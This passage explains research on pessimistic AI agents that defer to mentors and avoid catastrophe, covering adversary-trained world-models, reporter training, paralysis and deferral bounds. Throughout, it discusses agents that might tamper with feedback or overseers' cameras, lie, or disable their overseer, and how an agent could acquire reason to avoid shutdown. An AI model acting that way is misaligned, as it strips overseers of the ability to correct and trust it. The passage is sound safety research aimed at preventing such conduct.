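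Cohen thinks making an agent defer requires much less pessimism than a guarantee against all unprecedented disasters would. But Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and say that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes how developers might train such an agent. A second system, the adversary, learns a world-model that must fit the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. Within that limit, the adversary makes the agent's rewards as low as it can. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. Developers make the agent more pessimistic by letting the adversary's model fit the data less closely.

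The safety case assumes training data in which tampering with feedback always led to the lowest reward. The adversary can then choose a model in which all tampering is punished, because that model fits the data. It can do so even though the most probable explanation may be that people punish only the tampering they notice, which would let a successful attempt go unpunished. The agent can try out new ways of tampering in the chosen model and learn that they are punished too. Cohen argues that this keeps the agent from behaving unpredictably in situations it never met in training, a common problem in machine learning. Cohen makes the same argument about lying.

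The argument could apply to disabling an overseer, but the adversary can also make the overseer look bad. The overseer's good record can't rule out a model in which it turns hostile tomorrow. If that model is simple enough for the adversary to use, disabling the overseer and leaving it in place both look terrible, and the training gives the agent no reason to prefer keeping the overseer.

Overseers can use pessimism as well. Cohen applies it to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021: how to get an AI system to report what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. Training might produce a reporter that gives what the system knows, or one that gives what a person watching the vault's video feed would believe. Cohen suggests training many reporters and assuming the diamond is gone if any of them reports it missing. Overseers could check in the same way whether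 an agent has tampered with their cameras. They would get more false alarms, though, and if they shut down safe agents as a result, good behaviour would do less to protect an agent from shutdown.

### Does pessimism paralyse the agent?

If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act. Cohen's main answer is to add training data showing that some courses of action are fine, since the adversary's model has to fit those data too. Cohen and Hutter proved that a pessimistic agent with a mentor can eventually match the mentor's performance.

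Cohen also suggests making an agent pessimistic about only a few questions. It could assume the worst about whether it is lying, while using ordinary probabilities for far-fetched ideas, such as that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Developers could also look for training methods that make the dangerous models more complicated, so that less pessimism would be enough to keep the agent safe. Cohen argues that if pessimism did hamper the agent too much, the failure would be mild rather than catastrophic.

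A selectively pessimistic agent that assumed the worst only about its overseer's intentions would again have a reason to disable the overseer in advance. Developers would instead have to make it pessimistic about the effects of disabling the overseer. Whether an agent can fail gracefully also depends on its task, because an agent that is already flying a plane can't safely stop.

Cohen says the 2020 agent would need far too much computation to build, and that practical approximations might lose its safety guarantees. He also says an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, compared it to proposals that limit an agent's impact on the world. He doubted that any method that doesn't account for what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI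 techniques.

Golden Handcuffs has the same trade-off. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable and can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an achievement is beyond all its mentors, the agent may be unable to reach it either. They also prove that the expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where γ is the discount factor and w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it, and so doubles this limit. For an event that takes 50 bits to describe, L has to be at least 2⁵⁰, even ignoring the constant C. With γ at 0.9 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁷ steps. At one step per second, that is longer than the age of the universe. The agent might defer far less often in practice, but the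 theorem doesn't promise it.

Simpler designs detect novelty directly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks its mentor for help whenever its situation is too far from those it has already asked about. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole life. This standard is demanding because an agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

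*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. It has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it can decline to act in unfamiliar ones. Such an agent would leave its overseer in place by default, because disabling the overseer takes an action. But the guaranteed limit on its losses grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. The guarantee is therefore most useful when there are few features, and an agent that works with people would normally have to track many.
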